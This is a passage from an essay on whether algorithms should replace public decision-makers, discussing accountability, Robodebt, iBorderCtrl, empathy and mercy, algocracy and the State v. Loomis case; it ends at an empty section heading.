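The example assumes that the officials and the machine are equally accurate, but officials may be accurate partly because they fear blame. The people who design and run the machine may need the same fear, and a gap in responsibility would remove it. A family refused money it needs to live on also has a claim to redress and an explanation, and that claim seems more important than sparing an official's conscience.

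### Punishing in the community's name

Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, makes a separate argument that applies only to punishment. He compares two judges. Judge Judy works out each sentence herself, while Judge Joe always adopts the recommendation of a program that is as good at sentencing as Judy is. Taylor thinks Joe's court lacks something, even though its sentences are no worse.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a prison sentence, unlike a parking fine, expresses the community's condemnation. A longer sentence marks a crime as worse and shows the victim that her community takes her rights seriously. According to Taylor, Joe's sentences don't express this condemnation because he hasn't considered why one offender should be punished more than another. Joe can justify his general policy of relying on the program, but he can't answer for a particular sentence as his own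 decision. This would be a problem even if every sentence were right and nobody deserved blame.

Taylor's remedy is to give people with standing to act for the community meaningful control over sentences. This doesn't require a judge to decide each case, because those people could be staff at a public agency who design the program. A private company could also do the work under strict public instructions. If the program learns from data, people must also be able to understand why it recommends what it does. Thomsen's sentencing machine might meet these conditions if a legislature adopted the theory of punishment that the machine's programmers wrote out.

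In a published reply to Taylor, a critic doubts that the sentencing process has to condemn anyone, since the conviction and the punishment already do so. The critic adds that a judge who imposes a fixed fine for shoplifting can condemn the thief without choosing the amount. Similarly, a president could sincerely apologise to a mistreated minority and let an algorithm calculate the compensation.

These examples show that the person who announces a sentence need not have worked it out. They are weaker evidence against Taylor's demand for public control, because the fixed fine was chosen by a legislature, which acts for the community. And if one victim asked the president why she got half as much as her neighbour, it would be a poor answer that a program had set the amount. Taylor gives a good reason to keep sentencing algorithms under public control, but not to have a judge decide every case.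 His argument hardly applies to loans or jobs, because a lender that refuses someone isn't condemning her.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains, the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method, called income averaging, gives wrong results for anyone whose earnings vary.

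Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system calculates that she received A$500 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It therefore shows a debt of A$6,500, though she owes nothing. (These figures are also invented.)

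The government asked people to explain such discrepancies and issued a debt to anyone who didn't provide enough information. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their later benefits and taking money from their bank accounts. One mother told the Federal Court of Australia that her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt that she says he did not owe.

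Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't explain any of this, because the software did simple arithmetic and officials had warnings about it from the start. A Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023, and Beach quotes its main findings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year nevertheless said that no new legislation was necessary. It avoided mentioning averaging and said, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but the government kept using it.

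### Who paid for it

The government promised to refund the money it had taken and agreed to a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026 Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. But this money comes from taxpayers, including many of the scheme's victims, not from the officials responsible.

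Few officials received a formal penalty. An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The four who still worked in the public service received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The rest had left, and SBS reports that there was no framework for punishing former employees. Two of them had run departments. They need to declare the findings only if they seek work as government contractors within five years, according to The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*.

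The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

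The commission referred neither of them for prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that a criminal court could not use the evidence they gave the investigation, including key admissions, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that such commissions can compel testimony precisely because the law stops prosecutors from using it against the witness. The 2026 settlement also ended, without a trial, a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

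Robodebt is better evidence that sanctions often fail to deter people than that a machine leaves nobody to blame. The officials behind it were open to blame, dismissal and lawsuits, but none of this stopped them for more than four years. Critics of automation can still point out that a caseworker might have noticed that the student had no job when she claimed benefits, or refused to send the demand, whereas the software allowed a few officials' bad decision to affect hundreds of thousands of people.

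The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) fit this reading. The commission recommended that the government publish its algorithms for experts to examine, give people a clear way to challenge decisions, and consider creating a body to audit automated systems. It also recommended that the law allow disciplinary findings against former officials. It did not call for an end to automated decisions.

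### Judges and companies

The law protects judges from most lawsuits, which is a problem for the argument that powerful decision-makers must be open to sanctions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl believed she was having her appendix out and learned the truth only after she married. The court held that she could not sue the judge for damages, because he had been acting as a judge. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits would decide cases to protect themselves. The law therefore already gives up some accountability in the hope of better decisions, as defenders of algorithms propose to do.

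Judges' immunity has limits, since they can lose office for misconduct and go to prison for taking bribes. But these sanctions mainly deter corruption. An algorithm can't take a bribe, though its designers can. When a judge makes an honest mistake, an appeal court normally corrects the decision without punishing her, and it could correct an algorithm's mistake in the same way.

Companies can be sanctioned even if machines cannot, and legislatures could make them easier to sue. Employers are already liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. A legislature could make a lender liable for its algorithm's mistakes in the same way, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone could have foreseen them. It would also need to decide in advance whether the vendor or the user pays. Otherwise each can blame the other, as Workday does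 when it says that employers made all the decisions about Derek Mobley and the other applicants.

Such a law would provide compensation and a reason to be careful, but not a person who deserves blame. That probably matters little to someone wrongly refused a loan, since a payment and a corrected record give her most of what she needs. Someone who has wrongly spent a year in prison has a stronger claim to have a person answer for it, although under present law the judge would rarely have to.

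## The argument from empathy

People who suffer from a wrong decision want somebody to answer for it. Many also want decisions, even correct ones, to be made by someone who knows what it is like to be afraid, ashamed or short of money. Most judges have been at least one of these, while machines are usually thought never to have felt anything.

Critics who object to replacement for this reason make three different claims:

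1. Someone who can feel what another person feels will understand the case better, and so decide it better (understanding).
2. Only someone who feels for an offender can show him mercy (mercy).
3. People are entitled to a judge who could be in their place, even if a machine would reach the same result (role reversal).

Better machines could refute the understanding claim but not the role-reversal claim. Whether they could refute the mercy claim depends on whether mercy is a kind of result or a kind of motive.

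### Believing a frightened person

Asylum interviews ought to be a good case for the understanding claim. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there, for example because of her religion or politics. Suppose Amina tells an interviewer that the police in her country beat her for attending a protest. She has no documents, and nobody can safely ask the police whether it happened. The interviewer has to decide mainly from her story, considering how detailed it is, whether it matches what she said earlier and whether it fits what is known about the country.

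Amina fled from officials, and now she is talking to one through an interpreter. An interviewer who can imagine her fear may realise that a flat voice or a long silence isn't a sign that she is lying, and may ask the question again more gently. He will probably get a fuller story than a hostile colleague would.

But imagining oneself in Amina's place can also mislead. In 2002 the psychologist Jane Herlihy and colleagues reported interviewing 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice about the same events, weeks or months apart. Britain had already let the refugees stay, so they had no reason to lie, but they commonly changed details between interviews. An interviewer who is sure he would never forget the date of his own arrest could sincerely put himself in Amina's place and still disbelieve her. Knowledge of how memory works after a trauma would help him more, and a machine could use that knowledge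 too.

### A lie detector at the border

The European Union paid €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate part of this judgement. Its designers intended it for ordinary travellers at land borders rather than asylum seekers, and a guard still made the decision. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how the traveller answered questions from an animated border guard on her own computer while software watched her face through the webcam. At the border, a real guard saw a score out of 100 for her honesty.

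According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik's *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), the lie detector's developers had 32 people play truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive travellers got a false identity and packed a suitcase with soap powder that stood in for drugs. Everyone answered thirteen questions on camera, and the developers turned the video into 86,586 examples, each with 38 features such as left-eye blinks and increasing facial redness. A neural network trained on these examples recognised 74% of deception and 76% of truthfulness in people it hadn't seen.

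All those examples came from only 32 people, who had nothing at stake. The experiment included calm people telling the truth or pretending to lie, but nobody like Amina, who is telling the truth and terrified. If fear makes her blink and blush, the software might well treat that as a sign of lying.

The software would have done badly even if it had been as accurate at the border as in the laboratory. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that mass screening for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 travellers lie. The software would catch about 74 of them, but it would also flag about 2,420 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so only 3% of the people it flagged would be lying. According to Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers*, the project hoped to reach 85% accuracy, which would raise the share of flagged people who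 were lying to about 5%.

The system flagged The Intercept's reporter when she tried it at the border between Serbia and Hungary, marking four of her sixteen truthful answers as false and giving her a score of 48. She learned this only by making a request under data protection law. Techdirt's *EU funded automated deception detection border security project concludes* (2023) reports that the project's website later conceded that such mistakes could prejudice a guard against a traveller. The website also said there were no plans to introduce the system anywhere in the EU.

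According to the website, people also make these kinds of mistake, which is a fair point. In a large 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people could tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. iBorderCtrl is therefore evidence against reading honesty from faces, whether a person or a machine does it, and a human interviewer who trusts his feeling that Amina "seems genuine" is relying on a method that hardly works.

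The public has never seen the full documents. AI Regulation reports that Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, sued the responsible EU agency for them in March 2019. The agency had withheld papers, including the ethics adviser's first report, citing the commercial interests of the project's partners. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not properly examined part of his request and had released too little. Breyer appealed for more and lost in September 2023. Debandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, notes that the higher court still criticised some of the lower court's reasoning, because the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights didn't show that they had done so. The lawsuit was about access to documents, so it did not settle whether the lie detector was lawful.

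### Can a machine be merciful?

Mercy matters mainly in punishment, where an offender may hope that the judge will give him a lighter sentence than he deserves. Amina is asking for protection that refugees have a legal right to, and a borrower who can repay doesn't need mercy from the lender.

Dagan and Baron (2023), in *The Compassionate Computer*, argue that algorithms can be merciful to some extent and distinguish two kinds of mercy. Justice mercy corrects a punishment that would be unusually harsh for a particular person. For example, two years in prison may be the rest of a dying man's life, and programmers could write a rule that shortens the sentence in such cases. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable, so nobody can write a rule for it. Dagan and Baron think an algorithm could incorporate pure mercy mainly by learning from past cases.

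They are right about justice mercy, but critics can accept this. If the dying man's illness makes the usual sentence disproportionate, he deserves a shorter one. Their suggestion about pure mercy is less convincing. An algorithm trained on past leniency would identify the kinds of offenders judges had pitied, who might be the young and well-spoken ones. It would then be lenient to everyone with the same characteristics, turning an occasional gift into a policy, possibly a discriminatory one.

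Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. In a lecture summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Brennan-Marquez made the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice because nobody deserves mercy and legal rules can't fully explain it.

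The claim that a machine without feelings cannot show mercy is plausible if mercy is a motive. A lottery that freed one prisoner in a hundred would give some people less punishment than they deserved, but nobody would call it merciful. Mercy seems to require someone who could have insisted on the full punishment and chose not to for the offender's sake. If so, a machine without feelings could free the same people as a merciful judge without showing any of them mercy. But the prisoner goes home either way, and it isn't obvious how much he loses if he was freed without mercy.

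Some theorists think courts should not show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context* quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned mercy as a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality", and cites Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff among its defenders. Even if the defenders are right, mercy does not require a human judge in every case. If a machine set the sentences, a governor or a board could still have the power to shorten them, as many already do when judges set them.

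### A judge who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give the best-known argument for the role-reversal claim. They think it matters whether the person judging could also be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a shoplifter today could be a defendant next year, in front of jurors much like herself. She therefore judges with the thought that "there but for the grace of God go I", and through the verdict citizens rule themselves rather than being ruled by someone else. A machine will never be on trial, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say, only half-jokingly, that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants.

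They think role reversal would be a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines did better by every practical measure. They don't claim that jurors are more accurate.

Taken literally, however, the argument applies to few of the officials whom algorithms might replace, and it supports juries much better than it supports border guards. A loan officer might one day need a loan, but Amina's interviewer can't be in her place, because he is a citizen of the country where she is asking for asylum, and a wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction.

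Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a different problem. He is critical of machine judges himself, having also devised the syntax monster, but he thinks role reversal is valuable only because it serves other goals, which a society with AI judges might reach in other ways. One such goal might be stopping people from imposing punishments that they would never have to suffer. Citizens who voted for a sentencing machine would have to live under it themselves, which would give them a similar reason for restraint. Amina is again left out because she has no vote.

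In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that people who face life-changing decisions are owed someone who understands, as a fellow vulnerable human being, what the decision will do to them. On this view, a judge who sends someone to prison for life should endorse that sentence for that person and feel its weight. If she only reads out a machine's answer, she treats the prisoner as less than an equal, even if the answer is right. Susienka adds that judges and citizens who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop asking whether the laws they apply are good.

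Susienka overstates her case when she says that a probability gives us no information about an individual. Maria's 12% chance of default is a good reason to lend to her. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim, and it explains why a prisoner might object to being sentenced by a machine even if he doesn't think the sentence is too long. The main difficulty is that the argument also counts against many human decisions. A bail judge who hurries through a long list of cases probably doesn't feel much of the weight of each decision. Susienka limits her conclusion to some high-stakes cases and wants the public to decide which.

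### What people say they want

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, tested how much empathy matters to people when an AI decides a criminal case. Between 2021 and 2023, 793 students at two Swiss universities read descriptions of an AI that decided, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of a minor assault. Schenk varied whether the AI always made the same decision on the same facts and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students judged all four combinations, giving 3,007 ratings of how acceptable the AI was.

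Consistency raised the average rating by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large for students who cared a lot about their relations with other people as for those who cared less. Defenders of algorithms usually emphasise consistency, which may be the less persuasive of the two advantages.

These students found an AI that could empathise more acceptable, even though it still couldn't stand trial, so they didn't seem to be thinking only of role reversal. But Schenk did not ask them about a human judge, and he collected most of his data before the release of ChatGPT.

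Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, did compare people with machines. They randomly assigned 777 Americans to one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable it would be for a person, and for an automated system, to make the decision. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Decision | By a person | By an automated system |
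|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

People preferred human decisions in every scenario except health insurance, where the difference was not statistically significant. If role reversal were their main concern, the gap should have been largest for prison sentences, but the gaps for jobs and mortgages were at least twice as large. However, the prison scenario oddly involved a company's employees rather than a judge, which may be why most people disliked both options.

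Participants made all three claims in some form in their written answers. One person thought that employees would judge applicants well because they had probably "been in the same shoes". Others valued compassion, or a lender's ability to see why a young person or an immigrant has a short credit history. But participants also worried that interviewers would prefer people like themselves, and that sympathy would lead to wrong decisions about prisoners.

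### Uneven sympathy

Psychologists have good evidence for that last worry. In a 1995 experiment, Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They didn't describe the feelings of the other children who were waiting. About three-quarters of the participants who were asked to imagine how the girl felt moved her ahead of children with a stronger claim, compared with about a third of those who were asked to stay objective.

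Some people also find it harder to get sympathy. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral…* gives the example of autistic people, whose feelings others often fail to notice. If Amina were autistic, she might describe her beating without showing the distress an interviewer expects, and he might conclude that it never happened.

Asylum decisions vary widely between judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) showed that one judge at the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%. Across the country, female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges. These figures are old, but in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office also found large differences between judges after adjusting for differences between applicants.

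Nobody knows how much of this variation comes from empathy, since judges also differ in how they read the law and how much proof they expect. Still, the variation greatly weakens the understanding claim. If meeting frightened people and imagining their lives reliably led judges to the truth, two judges in one building would not be 83 percentage points apart. At least one of them must have been wrong very often. The understanding claim is defensible only in a modest form, that a sympathetic interviewer may draw out facts that a cold one would miss.

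The mercy claim holds in theory, because mercy is a gift, and a gift can be unequal without being unjust. But a court acts for the public, and if it is merciful mainly to people who resemble the judge, it is discriminating. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges but not the model, and on this point the model did better.

The objection does not refute the role-reversal claim, which is not about accuracy, but it does suggest that acting on the claim could cause serious harm. A wrongly refused refugee may be killed, whether or not the person who sent her back was capable of fear.

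### Kind words from a machine

Language models can sound more caring than people. In four experiments published in 2025, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 participants compare replies to people who had described emotional experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of the human writers, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. In one experiment, the human writers were trained crisis-line responders.

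The result makes it harder to argue that a machine can't recognise what someone is feeling, since participants would presumably not have found a reply compassionate if it missed the point. It therefore weakens the claim about understanding more. But participants rated short replies, and a model that writes a kind letter could still make a bad decision. The letter could even make a bad decision harder to challenge, if it leads Amina to believe that somebody listened carefully before refusing her.

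The mercy claim is largely unaffected, because a warmly worded refusal still denies the person what they asked for. The effect on the role-reversal claim depends on whether people care who is being kind to them. Rubin and colleagues tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, also published in 2025. They used replies written by AI but told some participants that a human had written them. Participants who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. So people value the same words more when they believe the writer could have felt the same way.

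Preferring a human decision-maker doesn't by itself give people a right to one, and they may give up that preference for something they want more. In the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. If the state owes Amina a human judge for her own sake, as Susienka's argument suggests, she should be able to decline one. She would have good reason to do so if a machine wrongly refused fewer people. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would find this harder to accept, because they see judgement as something citizens do together, which one defendant can't waive on behalf of the rest.

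## The argument against rule by technical experts

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value juries partly because citizens govern themselves through them. If they are right, it also matters who writes the rules that a judging machine applies. In a democracy, legislators decide what a law is for, courts decide what it requires, and front-line officials decide how it applies to individuals. Critics say that automation hands part of all three jobs to engineers, software vendors and the managers who sign the contracts, none of whom were elected. They call the result technocracy (government by people with technical expertise) or algocracy (government in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them). This objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

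### The politics of one number

Suppose a court buys a tool that predicts whether defendants will miss court and recommends jail for anyone above a certain risk. Let *L* be the harm of jailing someone who would have come back, *H* the harm of releasing someone who then misses court, and *p* the chance that a defendant will miss court. Jail does less expected harm than release when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or when *p* is above *L* / (*L* + *H*). An engineer who sets the threshold at 20% is therefore treating a missed court date as four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, and lowering the threshold to 10% means treating it as nine times as bad.

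Suppose 1,000 defendants have risks of missing court between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%. Lowering the threshold for detention from 20% to 10% would jail all of them. That would prevent 150 missed court dates but also jail 850 people who would have turned up. A legislature would have to debate such a change in public, but a vendor can make it in a software update.

Choosing what to predict is also a policy decision. In New York, a tool that predicted new arrests instead of missed court dates would quietly change the purpose of bail. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that when a written policy is vague, the programmers who turn it into code may fill the gaps themselves and so take over the authority to define the policy.

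Politicians may not notice any of this. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to algorithms, note in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that government agencies mostly treat buying such software as a routine operational matter that doesn't need a minister's approval.

### The threat of algocracy

The best-known version of the objection comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, who models it on an older argument about rule by the wise. The philosopher David Estlund worried that anyone who judges governments purely by their results may have to accept "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. The argument he had in mind runs as follows:

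1. We should judge whether public decision-making is legitimate by outcomes that are good or bad whatever procedure produced them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach the good outcomes.
3. If there are such people, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in a knowledgeable elite.

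Estlund rejects the conclusion. Knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule, he thinks, because a government that coerces people owes them a justification that they can understand and accept. Danaher observes that people can favour an algorithm for the same reason that they might favour a wise elite, namely that it gets better results, and that it may be even harder to understand. His own argument is short:

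1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Critics of automation often use "legitimacy" loosely, and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticizes them for rarely engaging with political philosophers' work on it. Danaher uses the word to mean the property that gives a coercive decision its rightful authority, and he thinks it depends on both results and procedures. Someone who cared only about results could defend cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedures mattered, a respectful hearing for everybody would be enough to justify a disastrous decision.

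Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. The company's software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. It is easy to see why this saves money, but no worker can find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration will go the same way, one useful program at a time. Trade secrets and official secrecy hide some programs, machine learning makes others hard to interpret, and many programs make sense only in combination with others that different teams wrote. He thinks citizens must be able to question the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders.

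The argument is less clear about what algorithms take away from citizens. Citizens have never helped choose whose taxes to audit, and few could say how the tax office does it. But they could vote out the government in charge, and anyone harmed by a decision could demand reasons for it. The argument would be stronger if it focused on those two powers.

Danaher doesn't want governments to give up algorithms, because catching more tax evaders pays for services that people need. But he doubts the obvious remedies. Courts that reviewed an algorithm would need experts to explain it, which would bring back rule by the wise. Citizens might each have an AI assistant to explain government software, an idea that language models have since made practical. But somebody else would design the assistant. Danaher also cites evidence from chess teams of a person and a computer, in which strong human players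 could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. People with good assistants may learn to defer to them instead of understanding the software themselves.

### What the public must be able to check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must have the right to use their power and must use it within known limits, and that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions. He calls this the publicity requirement. Suppose a town picks 100 litter wardens by computer, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter. She really is a warden, but nobody can confirm it, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

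He also says that people used to be able to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS can do it by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Someone has to choose between the definitions, but it is odd for a private company to do so for dozens of jurisdictions.

Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised it, though they needn't follow the mathematics. Officials owe this explanation to the whole political community, so where public disclosure would help people cheat, they can give it to elected representatives in private. Robodebt failed this test because the officials who proposed it kept income averaging out of the Cabinet papers.

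Defenders of algorithms object that a patient would rather have a drug that works than one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that in medicine, trials show what works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share interests, while in government all three conditions are often missing. He goes too far when he says that nobody could conceivably run a randomised trial of predictions used in pretrial detention, since researchers have run one on the PSA. But a trial can only measure missed court dates and days in jail. It can't settle how to weigh one against the other, and the public needs to see that choice.

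### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on secret algorithms began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

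Loomis asked to be resentenced. He said he couldn't check whether his score was accurate because the company treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, since they came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. The judge also had other information about him, and had said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. The court accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

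But the Wisconsin court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps its method secret;
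- the scores describe groups rather than individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS labels too many minority offenders high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. The justices had asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. Yet the court had turned down the developer's request to file a brief.

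The court's answer about accuracy is weak. Loomis could check whether the company had his age right, but he couldn't find out how much his age counted against him, or argue that it should count for less. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it.

The technology did not require this secrecy, though. COMPAS's developer could have published the tool's weights, as the PSA's developer did. The case is therefore a good argument against letting courts buy secret tools, but a much weaker one against algorithms in general.

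### Officials who can say no

Software can take power from front-line officials even when its workings are public. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore says that officials protect citizens by arguing with their superiors, working slowly on orders they dislike and sometimes disobeying. Livermore thinks that even an elected government should meet this resistance, which theories of management usually treat as a defect, because it slows down hasty or tyrannical decisions, and a program doesn't provide it. He thinks officials need institutions in which they can disagree with one another and win, and that isolated clerks clicking "approve" wouldn't help.

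For example, in March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other groups it classes as terrorist, and would revoke the visas of those it found. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, and says the students saw no evidence against them. Without software, the department would have needed a large staff to read the posts, and some of them might have objected or given a student the benefit of the doubt.

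Disobedience is just as useful to officials who want to deny people their rights. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, whereas a website would have continued to issue them. A similar difficulty arises in Livermore's discussion of Albania, whose government has announced that an AI system will choose its suppliers, to end corruption in contracts worth over a billion dollars a year. He finds this defensible, but worries that it could stop officials from using contracts to bring new communities into politics or to build alliances against the ruling coalition. A company that lost a contract for either reason might consider that corruption too.

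The argument from resistance therefore works best for powers that a government could turn against its critics or an unpopular minority, such as arrest, surveillance and deportation, where slowness is often an acceptable drawback. It is a weak argument for having clerks calculate pensions.

Language models complicate Livermore's claim that an algorithm always obeys, because they refuse some requests, but their developers decide which ones. Lazar complains that GPT-4's grounds for refusing were entirely opaque, so a government that relied on a model's refusals would give the vendor a veto over public policy.

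### Opaque officials and uninformed voters

Several philosophers think that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human government meets. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. A bank manager can explain in a few sensible sentences why she refused a loan, but she can't describe what happened in her brain, and the applicant's untidy clothes may have influenced her without her knowing. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they want the kind we accept from people, which cites goals and beliefs, rather than an account of the machine's internal workings.

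This is a good reply to anyone who demands that citizens understand every step in a neural network, but Lazar doesn't demand that. He answers that an institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide without knowing what anyone was thinking. An appeal court can examine a judge's stated reasons even if they aren't the real ones. The charge of a double standard also doesn't excuse a company that refuses to publish its formula.

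Chomanski (2022) responds directly to Danaher. He first proposes a weaker premise, that people's inability to understand a decision or take part in it is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think it less legitimate. He then shows that publishing the code may not be enough to remove even this concern. If a city must consult the public before it changes a law, but holds the meeting in a place that people can reach only by helicopter, hardly anyone can attend even though everyone is allowed to. Published code is similarly inaccessible to people who can't afford to learn how to read it, and they are often the people whom benefits software assesses.

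But Chomanski ends up defending the use of algorithms. One vote hardly ever changes an election, so most voters sensibly don't study policy. They already don't understand how human officials decide, so they may lose little if algorithms replace those officials. He also imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and is prone to bias and bad moods. She does better when she takes advice from a sage who never explains herself. If the queen developed a knack that made her more accurate still, but that she couldn't put into words, we would welcome it. Chomanski concludes that we should equally welcome her deferring to the sage whenever they disagree, if that made her just as accurate.

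The story leaves out the loss of democratic control, which worries the critics most. The queen's subjects never chose her, so they have no such control to lose when she defers to someone else. Voters' ignorance also matters less than Chomanski suggests, because journalists, opposition politicians and lawyers study government decisions on their behalf. A tribunal could reject Robodebt's income averaging even if most victims didn't understand it, but the tribunal had to know that the government was using it.

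Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so Volkov thinks that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics need new grounds for their objection. This may be true of a machine that ruled alone, but for now a government or a court chooses to use the algorithm, and it still has a duty to give reasons.

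### Elected goals and expert machines

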